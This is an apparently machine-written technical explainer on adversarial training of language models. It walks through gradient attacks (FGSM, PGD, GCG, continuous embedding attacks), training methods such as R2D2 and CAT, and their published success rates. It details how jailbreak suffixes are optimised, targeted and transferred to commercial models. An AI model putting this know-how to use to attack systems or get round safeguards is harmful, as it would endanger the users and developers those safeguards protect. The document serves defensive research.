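# Gradient-based attacks on language model inputs as the inner step of adversarial training

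## What adversarial training is and how gradients find bad inputs

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to behave well on inputs chosen to make it behave badly. It alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the model fixed and searches, within stated limits, for the input on which the model does worst. The outer step adjusts the model to do better on that input. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and now apply it to large language models, mostly to stop them from helping with harmful requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) counts it among the most effective defences for that purpose. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, call it a standard defence, but they also found that a model trained this way often continues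 to comply once an attacker has forced the first few words of a compliant answer.

### Tokens, gradients and jailbreaks

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers. Later layers turn these vectors into new ones, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. To generate an answer, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

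Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the output the trainer wants. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that could be changed, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. The same computation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, which an attacker can use to change the input so that the loss rises.

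In refusal training, developers teach a chat model to decline harmful requests, for instance by fine-tuning it on such requests paired with polite refusals. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Adversarial example" is an older, broader term for any modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave.

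Jailbreak methods are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack obtains the unwanted behaviour. Tests need to include attacks because a model that refuses plain harmful requests can still comply under attack. On the standard requests in *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, the ASR for Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, was 0.0% when testers put the requests plainly. It was 43.9% under Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to pick replacement tokens.

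The rate also depends on who or what judges the answers, so success rates from different judges are not directly comparable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "My apologies". That rule counts nonsense as a success and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead used a trained classifier of harmful answers that agrees well with human judges.

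### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two searches as one formula, which later work on language models has taken over:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell^{*}(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad \ell^{*}(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The right-hand part of the formula is the inner maximisation. For an input x with correct output y, it finds the change δ, among those the attacker may make, that gives the highest loss L. We call this highest loss ℓ*. The outer minimisation then chooses the weights θ that make the average of ℓ* over the data D as small as possible.

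S is the perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker may make, and the trainer has to fix it before starting. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by at most a radius ε. If the maximum loss within S is small, no permitted change can fool the model, which is a stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on the true maximum, which a real search may not reach. A weak inner search therefore trains the model on easy cases and also makes the finished model look safer than it is.

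Danskin's theorem, a classical result, means that the outer step does not require the gradient of the whole inner search. The trainer can take the worst input found, treat it as an ordinary training example and compute the usual weight gradient there. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues used this method anyway and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

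Akhondzadeh and colleagues restate the problem for a model that should refuse harmful requests:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\,[h(x,y)]\right]$$

Here x is a harmful request and A(x) is the set of prompts that an adversary can build from it without changing its intent. The model π samples an answer y, and h records whether that answer helps with the request. The quantity inside the brackets is the probability of compliance under the best available attack. This is the right objective, but it is awkward to optimize because h is computed on sampled text and so provides no gradient with respect to the prompt. Gradient methods therefore need a differentiable substitute, normally the probability of some particular words.

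### Projected gradient descent and its one-step form

The earliest searches for adversarial examples used a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

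The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the most damaging change possible under the pixel limit. Invisible changes can matter so much because their effects add up across the input. If a linear function takes n numbers and its weights have average size m, moving each number by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

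On handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. After adversarial training, the error rate on such examples was 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss.

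Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks at the slope afresh before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest permitted point. Each attack step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The method is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With a single step of size ε from the original input, PGD becomes FGSM.

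Mądry and colleagues tested how good PGD's solutions are by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were similar, without outliers, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They trained with 40 PGD steps on handwritten digits and 7 on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the digit model was 89.3% accurate and the photograph model 45.8%. Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples with a large radius learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. With a small radius, the loss was often close enough to linear that one step found nearly the same point as many steps.

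*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of linear pieces and found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. FGSM can still raise the loss when the assumption fails, but its one step is no longer guaranteed to reach the maximum.

The sign function gives the best single step when the radius limits the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number. If the radius instead limits the straight-line length of the change (the L2 norm), the best single step is the gradient divided by its length and multiplied by ε. Miyato and colleagues used this version on text, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it under a separate name, Fast Gradient L2.

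### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy model reads two numbers and decides whether to refuse. Its refusal score is w·x + 0.2, with weights w = (0.6, 0.8), and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. For the input x = (1, 0), the score is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the model refuses with probability 0.69. The attacker wants to make that probability as low as possible and may move x a total distance of at most 1.

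The loss is the negative logarithm of the refusal probability. Its gradient with respect to x points directly against w at every position. The attacker rescales the gradient to length 0.4, so each step is (−0.24, −0.32).

| Attack step | Total shift of x | Length before projection | Score | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
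| 2 | (−0.48, −0.64) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (−0.60, −0.80) | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | (−0.60, −0.80) | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The first two steps each lower the score by 0.4. A third step would take it to −0.4, but the total shift would then have length 1.2, so the projection shortens the shift to length 1 and the score ends at −0.2. Every later step pushes outward in the same direction, and the projection returns it to the same point.

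One step of length 1 would have reached that point. The score is linear in x, so its gradient points in the same direction everywhere, and recomputing it at each PGD step adds no information. In a deep network the direction changes along the way, so the extra steps can help. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that FGSM is exact for logistic models of this kind. Their model for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images.

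A step of length 1 in the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to w, leaves the score at 0.8. Random noise is a weak attack for the same reason. If the limit of 1 applied to each coordinate separately instead of to the step's length, the sign method would shift x by (−1, −1) and lower the score to −0.6, a refusal probability of 0.35. A radius therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

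The outer minimisation then updates the weights. One gradient step at the attacked point (0.4, −0.8), with a learning rate of 1, changes w to about (0.82, 0.36) and the constant from 0.2 to 0.75. This raises the refusal probability at that point from 0.45 to 0.69. But the change in w also changes the attacker's best direction, and a new search finds a point where the probability is slightly lower, at 0.66. Adversarial training therefore repeats the search as the weights change. The increase in the constant is a separate concern, because it raises the refusal score of every input, including harmless ones.

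### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack makes the right output less likely by increasing its loss, while a targeted attack makes a chosen bad output more likely by decreasing its loss. The two attacks are equivalent in the toy model because it has only two outcomes. They differ in a language model, where an attack that makes a refusal improbable may produce gibberish instead of the chosen bad output.

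Attacks on chat models are therefore mostly targeted, commonly at the opening of a compliant answer. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to discuss only bread, and a user wants a soup recipe. The attacker would search for a change to the prompt that makes "Sure, here is a soup recipe" as probable as possible. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, uses the negative log-probability of such an opening as its loss, in the hope that a model that has begun to comply will continue. This loss is a smooth substitute for the verdict on whether the model complied, but it ignores all the other ways an answer could begin.

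The choice also changes the min-max problem. In the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, the inner search makes a particular harmful answer more likely, while the outer update makes that answer less likely and a safe one more likely. The two steps no longer optimise the same loss in opposite directions, so the attack is not necessarily the worst case for the loss that training minimises. They mention a separate attack that makes the safe answer less likely as an alternative, but leave it for later work because it requires extra computation.

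### Why text is harder than images

A word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount. Each token is usually represented as a one-hot vector, a long row of zeros with a single 1, and Miyato and colleagues point out that such vectors admit no infinitesimal change. The gradient still gives the direction in which the loss would rise, but a short step in that direction does not land on a token. The nearest real token may be far away, where the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss.

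A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token suffixes, far too many to try them all. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes the inner maximisation over tokens as a hard combinatorial problem and lists the usual approximations: gradient-guided token substitution, greedy or genetic search, and a second model trained to write the attacks.

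For a time, this difficulty seemed to protect models. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo, 2023) reported that existing text attacks could not reliably break aligned chat models. Carlini and colleagues distrusted this result because brute-force search found adversarial inputs where those attacks failed, and because models that also accepted images were easy to break by altering the image. They conjectured that better text attacks would achieve the same control. The GCG paper appeared the following month.

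Text also has no natural radius within which changes preserve meaning. People do not notice a small enough change to an image, and the picture keeps its meaning. Changing every word of a harmful request can leave its intent intact, while adding one "not" can reverse it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues stress a further difficulty with outputs. A classifier gives one label, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and an answer that opens with a refusal can still turn harmful later.

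### Three places to intervene

An attacker can change the tokens, the embeddings or the hidden activations. A user of a chat service can change only the tokens, which leads to the combinatorial search just described. Changing the other two requires access to the model's internals, which a trainer always has. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so PGD applies almost as it does to images.

In an embedding attack, the prompt passes through the tokenizer and embedding layer as usual, and the attacker then adds a small vector to each embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues keep each shifted embedding within a set radius of the original and train on the shifted embeddings, which they call continuous adversarial training. The shifted embeddings generally don't correspond to words. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that their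 embedding attack, which had no radius limit, ended at points that correspond to no text.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes attacks on hidden activations by splitting the model into two functions. The first turns text into the activations of some layer, and the second turns those activations into output probabilities. The attacker perturbs the activations, and latent adversarial training trains the model against these perturbations. If the first function is just the embedding layer, the attack is the same as an embedding attack.

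Neither kind of internal attack resembles what a user can type, and a small ball around one token's embedding may not contain any other token's embedding. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues concluded in 2016 that their method was no longer a defence against an adversary, and proposed it only as a way to make text classifiers more accurate. In 2024, however, Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on embedding attacks made chat models more resistant to attacks made of real tokens.

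## Searching for harmful inputs token by token

The most direct way to prepare a model for attacks made of real tokens is to search for such attacks during training. Since 2023 the usual search method has been GCG, which leaves the request unchanged, adds a suffix of typically 20 tokens, and improves the suffix one token at a time.

GCG needs the model's weights, which users of a hosted chat service don't have. But suffixes found on one model often work on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues optimised a few suffixes on open models and tested them on the commercial models of 2023. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of those to GPT-4.

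### One step of GCG

The attacker starts with a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and a target string, such as "Sure, here is a soup recipe" in the earlier example of the bread assistant. The loss is the target's negative log-probability:

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p_{\theta}(t_i \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

Here x is the request, s is the suffix and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target. The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", a suffix telling the model to forget the soup and tell a joke would also score well.

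To use gradients on tokens, the attacker treats the choice of token as if it were continuous. A model finds a token's embedding by multiplying the token's one-hot vector by a table of embeddings. The loss is therefore a function of every entry in that vector, including the zeros, and has a slope with respect to each. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which proposes a variant of GCG, derives this slope with the chain rule. In slightly different notation, it is

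$$g_{r,v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{r,v}} = \mathbf{w}_v \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{z}_r} L$$

where E_{r,v} is the one-hot entry for token v at position r, w_v is that token's embedding, and z_r is the embedding now at position r. The difference g_{r,v} − g_{r,u} estimates how much the loss would change if v replaced the current token u. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, one backward pass gives 640,000 slopes.

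One attack step then runs as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current suffix to obtain all the slopes.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. Over 20 positions this gives 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. For each, pick a position at random and put in a random token from its shortlist, leaving the other 19 tokens alone.
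4. Run the model forward on all 512 candidates, compute their actual losses, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

The best candidate tested replaces the old suffix even if its loss is higher than the old suffix's, so the loss can rise between steps. Each step tests at most a tenth of the shortlist, so it can miss the best replacement on it.

### Why the gradient only makes the shortlist

Real tokens lie far apart, so estimates based on the gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss is (a − 1)² + b², where (a, b) is the embedding at a single position. The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). Four other tokens could replace it.

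| Candidate | Embedding | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | (3, 2) | −5 | 8 |
| flour | (1.5, −0.5) | −2 | 0.5 |
| crust | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.6 | 0.08 |
| rain | (−1, 0) | 3 | 4 |

The gradient correctly rules out "rain", which lies in the wrong direction, but it ranks the other three words in the reverse of their true order. "Oven" comes first because it is far away, and the linear estimate of the loss keeps falling with distance, even well past the point where the real loss starts to rise. An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "oven" and raise the loss from 1 to 8. An attacker who shortlisted the top three words and ran a forward pass on each would find "crust", which has the lowest real loss.

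*TAO-Attack* identifies the same weakness in GCG's ranking. The dot product depends on both how well a replacement lines up with the downhill direction and how long the move is, so a long move in a poor direction can outrank a short one in a good direction. The paper proposes giving priority to direction, which would put "crust" first in the example.

Some older methods use the gradient for more than shortlisting tokens. PEZ and GBDA adjust continuous stand-ins for the tokens by gradient descent, then convert the result into real tokens. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, output exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings, while PEZ and GBDA succeeded for none. However, the comparison was uneven because GCG used far more forward passes per run.

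The comparison with AutoPrompt, GCG's closest predecessor, was fairer. Both methods use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then score the candidates exactly. The only difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. With the same number of candidates and steps as GCG, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the strings on Vicuna 7B. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it produced 3%, compared with GCG's 57%.

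### Counting the passes

A step with 512 candidates takes 513 forward passes, one for each candidate and one to compute the gradient, plus one backward pass. A PGD step on embeddings takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Testing every single-token replacement would take about 640,000 forward passes per step, so using the gradient to shortlist candidates greatly reduces the computation. Exact scoring of the shortlist still accounts for nearly all the computation that remains.

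Finding one suffix takes 256,500 forward passes over the usual 500 steps. GPUs can process many candidates at once, which reduces the elapsed time but not the amount of computation. All candidates share the text before the suffix, so attackers can avoid some computation by having the model process that text once and reusing the stored results. The code for *HarmBench* has an option for this, which helps most when a request comes with a long document.

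*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) speeds up a different part of the step by replacing the backward pass with a predicted gradient. It uses this gradient to make the shortlist, then scores the candidates exactly as before. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, removing it saves less than 1% of the computation in a step with 512 candidates. The saving is proportionally larger when the batch is small.

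### An early attempt without the search

The first published attempt at adversarial training against these suffixes left out the inner search because it required too much computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues noted that finding a single attack string could take hours on several GPUs, while strong adversarial training for images used fewer than ten gradient steps per update. They estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models.

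They used harmful prompts written by people instead. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on ordinary instructions, but 20% of the time they drew a harmful prompt and trained the model to refuse it. They did the same with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Harmful prompts in training | Success of plain requests | Success with a GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
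| LLaMA 7B | none | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca 7B | 20% | 89% | 95% |

The training had almost no effect on the attack. A second version also pushed the model away from the harmful answers in the dataset, which left it repeating "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions. With fewer harmful prompts in the mix, the model repeated a single token over and over.

This result is weak evidence against the min-max method, although for several years people cited it as a negative result for adversarial training of language models. Nobody searched for inputs on which the current model failed, so there was no inner maximisation. The model also still complied with 89% to 94% of undisguised harmful requests. It had barely learned to refuse, so there was little reason to expect it to refuse under attack.

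### R2D2 and its pool of test cases

In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues put GCG itself into the training loop, in a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Each test case pairs a prompt that GCG can modify with a target string. Optimising one test case from scratch for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100 (a data-centre GPU), much too slow to repeat at every update.

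Their solution was to keep the test cases. R2D2 holds a pool of 180 and works on them throughout training:

1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 GCG steps on each against the current weights, starting from wherever the last visit left off, and put the improved versions back.
3. Update the weights once. The loss lowers the probability of the target strings, raises that of a fixed refusal and includes ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities.
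4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool, or 36 test cases, so that their searches begin afresh.

The run started from Mistral 7B, a base model without chat training, and lasted 500 updates. It took 16 hours on eight A100s.

Five GCG steps can change at most five tokens, so they would achieve little on a new suffix, but R2D2 uses them to continue an old search. One weight update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that worked before the update is usually a much better starting point than a row of exclamation marks. Over the whole run, the trainer makes 4,000 draws from the pool, about 22 per test case, so each test case gets roughly 110 GCG steps. Resets divide those steps among several successive searches. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea of continuing old searches from work on faster adversarial training for image classifiers.

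Optimising all 4,000 drawn cases from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, while the complete R2D2 run took 128, including weight updates.

This lowers the quality of the attacks. Each update draws 8 test cases from a pool of 180, so about 22 updates pass between visits to the same test case. By then its suffix is out of date, and the last visit ended with an update that trained the model to resist it. Five steps may or may not be enough to make the suffix effective again. The pool can also drift toward similar suffixes that all exploit the same weakness, which is why Mazeika and colleagues added the resets.

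### Where R2D2's protection held

R2D2 was the most robust model against GCG in the 2024 comparison. The attack succeeded in 5.9% of cases against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat. The two Llama models had previously been the most resistant to GCG, after several rounds of training against attacks written by people. Running GCG for more steps didn't overcome R2D2's defence, because the search could no longer reach a low loss.

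Other attacks did much better. PAIR uses a second language model to write a readable prompt, look at the answer and try again. TAP does the same along several branches at once. In the stochastic few-shot attack, a language model writes new prompts from examples of earlier ones that came close to working. AutoDAN evolves new jailbreaks from handwritten ones. The table gives success rates over all 400 text requests in the benchmark; its GCG figures differ slightly from those in the paper's main text.

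| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because its developers fine-tuned the same base model as R2D2 with similar code. R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did, but the gap was 64 points for GCG and only 6 for TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack. Even the large gaps don't measure the effect of the GCG search alone. Zephyr had no training to avoid harmful answers, so any refusal training would presumably have produced some of the improvement.

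R2D2's protection was narrow. Llama 2 7B Chat was about six times as vulnerable as R2D2 to GCG but only a fifth as vulnerable to PAIR, and it was safer on average across all the attacks.

Oddly, adding a GCG suffix made R2D2 more likely to refuse harmful requests. It complied with 14.2% of plain requests but only 5.5% of those with a suffix. When requests came with a background document, the rates were 48.0% without a suffix and 21.0% with one. One explanation is that R2D2 trains the model to refuse prompts that GCG has altered, so the model partly learned to refuse in response to garbled tokens. That would also fit its weakness against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts read like normal text.

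The effect on general ability looked modest. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model from the same family. MT-Bench doesn't measure needless refusals, which later turned out to be a problem with R2D2.

### Token-level training since 2024

R2D2 was one run on one model. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, against GCG. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They attached these matrices only to parts of the attention layers. With 20-token suffixes, a run took 11.7 to 13.8 hours, depending on the model.

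These runs reproduced both sides of the R2D2 result. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success of the suffix attacks in their tests by at least 30% in every setting, including suffixes several times longer than those in training. Two suffix attacks that the models had not met in training, AmpleGCG and a gradient-based attack also called AutoDAN, fell to nearly zero in most cases. Protection against PAIR was again weaker, and it varied a great deal between models:

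| Attack and model | No adversarial training | GCG training, 20-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna 7B | 84% | 42% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 25% |
| DeepInception on Vicuna 7B | 76% | 0% |
| DeepInception on Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% |

DeepInception hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. Its prompts are readable and contain no optimised suffix, yet training against GCG stopped it completely. Whether an attack is readable therefore doesn't by itself determine whether token-level training stops it. The more important difference may be that PAIR rewrites its prompt in response to each refusal, while DeepInception uses a fixed template. Training with longer suffixes didn't help against PAIR, whose success rate on Vicuna was 55% after training with 50-token suffixes.

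Training on suffixes may also leave a model vulnerable to adversarial tokens placed before the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran the same GCG search on prefixes. On Qwen2.5 7B, prefixes succeeded for 60% of requests and suffixes for 45%. On Mistral 7B, suffixes did better, with 94% against 71%. Position also mattered after the search was finished. Prefixes optimised on Vicuna succeeded 83% of the time in their original place and 99% when the attacker could try them at either end. These were ordinary chat models, so the figures don't show how well a model trained on suffixes would resist prefixes. But training only on suffixes leaves prefixes out of the perturbation set, and testing only on suffixes won't reveal the gap. Searching for prefixes also takes more compute, because a change at the start of the prompt forces the model to reprocess everything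 after it.

The attacks have continued to improve. *Claudini* (2026) gave an AI agent a collection of GCG-style attacks with their results and had it repeatedly design, program and test new ones. The agent found algorithms that outperformed the existing ones. The evaluation used target strings the agent had not worked with, and in some cases new models too. Better attacks could give adversarial training harder cases for the same number of passes, but a model that withstands the 2023 version of GCG may fail against a newer one.

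The main objection is still the amount of computation required. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) call adversarial training computationally infeasible for modern language models, partly because of the repeated search over tokens. The half-day runs by Fu and colleagues show that this claim is too strong for small models, but they don't suggest that the method would be feasible on models many times larger. He, Lin and colleagues searched over hidden activations instead, while still aiming to defend against attacks made of real tokens.

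Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise a second objection in *SecPO*: GCG's garbled strings are easy to filter out. *SecPO* defends AI agents against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. The evidence on filters is fairly good, though old. In 2023, Jain and colleagues rejected any prompt that a language model found too improbable, which caught practically every GCG suffix but also rejected 6% to 9% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the version of the filter. Filters also don't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave the filter out. Chen and colleagues did not use gradients for the inner search. They trained on readable injections that another language model wrote, taking the best of 240 attempts for each training example.

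## Attacking word vectors instead of words

GCG uses nearly all its computation to test replacement tokens one by one. An embedding attack can follow the gradient directly, so it has no candidates to test.

Schwinn and colleagues showed in 2023 how much faster it is to attack word vectors than words. With no limit on how far the vectors could shift, their attack took an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes to make Llama 2 7B Chat start a compliant answer, and it succeeded on every request in a standard set of harmful requests. They presented the attack as a danger of open models, since it requires the weights. A year later, Xhonneux and colleagues limited the shifts to a radius and used the attack as the inner search of continuous adversarial training (CAT).

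### What the attacker may change

For a prompt x with n tokens, the perturbation set of CAT is

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\;:\;\|\delta_i\|_2\le \varepsilon\,\bar{m}\ \text{ for every } i\}$$

Here δᵢ is the shift of the i-th token's embedding, and m̄ is the average length of the model's token embeddings. With ε = 0.05, each embedding may move by up to 5% of that average. The radius is relative to m̄ because embedding scales differ between models, so a shift that is tiny in one model could be huge in another.

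The limit on perturbation size applies to each token's vector separately, so a longer prompt allows a larger total perturbation. The attack can't change the number or order of the tokens, so the set of allowed perturbations excludes GCG suffixes and prompts rewritten by PAIR.

Xhonneux and colleagues' table of training settings lists CAT radii of 0.3 for Gemma and Phi-3, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2. Their main text gives 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3, but the table is more reliable because it lists the settings for each run.

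### The search step by step

The search needs a harmful request and a harmful answer ŷ to aim for. It then runs as follows, with the weights fixed:

1. Look up the embeddings of the request's tokens and add the current shifts.
2. Run the model forward and compute the log-probability of ŷ.
3. Run it backward to get the gradient of that log-probability with respect to every number in every shift.
4. Raise each number by the step size α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if the gradient is negative.
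5. If a token's shift is now longer than the radius, shorten it to the radius and keep its direction.
6. Return to the first step, until ten attack steps are complete.

In one line, with E(x) for the original embeddings and Π for the projection in the fifth step:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

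This is targeted PGD. Each step changes every token's vector, whereas a GCG step changes one token. Ten steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes. The five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on each test case take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, about 128 times as many passes in total. CAT therefore doesn't need R2D2's pool of half-finished attacks.

To see what the search does to one token, suppose the bread assistant from earlier receives a request for a soup recipe, and the target is again "Sure, here is a soup recipe". Each embedding has only two numbers, the average embedding length is 2 and ε is 0.1, so the radius is 0.2. The embedding of "soup" is (1.2, 1.6), its gradient is (0.03, −0.5) and the step size is 0.1.

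The first step shifts the embedding by (0.1, −0.1), which has length 0.14. If the gradient keeps its signs, the second step brings the total shift to (0.2, −0.2). That has length 0.28, so the projection shortens it to (0.14, −0.14), which puts the embedding of "soup" at (1.34, 1.46). The nearest other token, "stew", is at (1.7, 1.0), which is 0.78 from the original embedding of "soup" and far outside the radius. Converting the attacked embedding back to the nearest token would therefore give "soup" again and leave the text of the request unchanged.

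The sign function fits this perturbation set poorly because it moves both numbers equally, although the second matters far more. The radius limits straight-line length, so the best single shift would be about (0.01, −0.20). By a linear estimate, that would raise the log-probability by 0.100, compared with 0.075 for the signed shift. The loss is usually modest in a real embedding too. If the thousands of numbers in the gradient are roughly normally distributed, a signed step achieves about 80% of the best possible gain. Schwinn and colleagues chose the sign function so that step size wouldn't depend on gradient size. Without it, their attack still worked but took about ten times as many steps.

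### Training on inputs that nobody can type

Since the shifted embeddings usually match no text, it may seem odd to train a model to refuse them.

Xhonneux and colleagues had two reasons to expect some benefit. Embedding attacks succeeded more often than text attacks and needed far less computation, so the same amount of computation allowed a stronger inner search. Earlier researchers had also trained BERT and similar language models on shifted embeddings, and those models generalised better to new data. Intuitively, a suffix and an embedding shift are two ways to make the same harmful answer probable, so a model that has learned to keep that answer improbable under one may also do so under the other.

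None of this follows from the min-max formula, so researchers had to test experimentally whether the protection would extend to text. Researchers offered a theory of it only later, for much simpler models.

### Results on five small models

Xhonneux and colleagues used LoRA to train five open chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on harmful requests from HarmBench, always with "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities. A second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), uses the same attack but replaces the conversations with a loss that keeps the model close to its original version.

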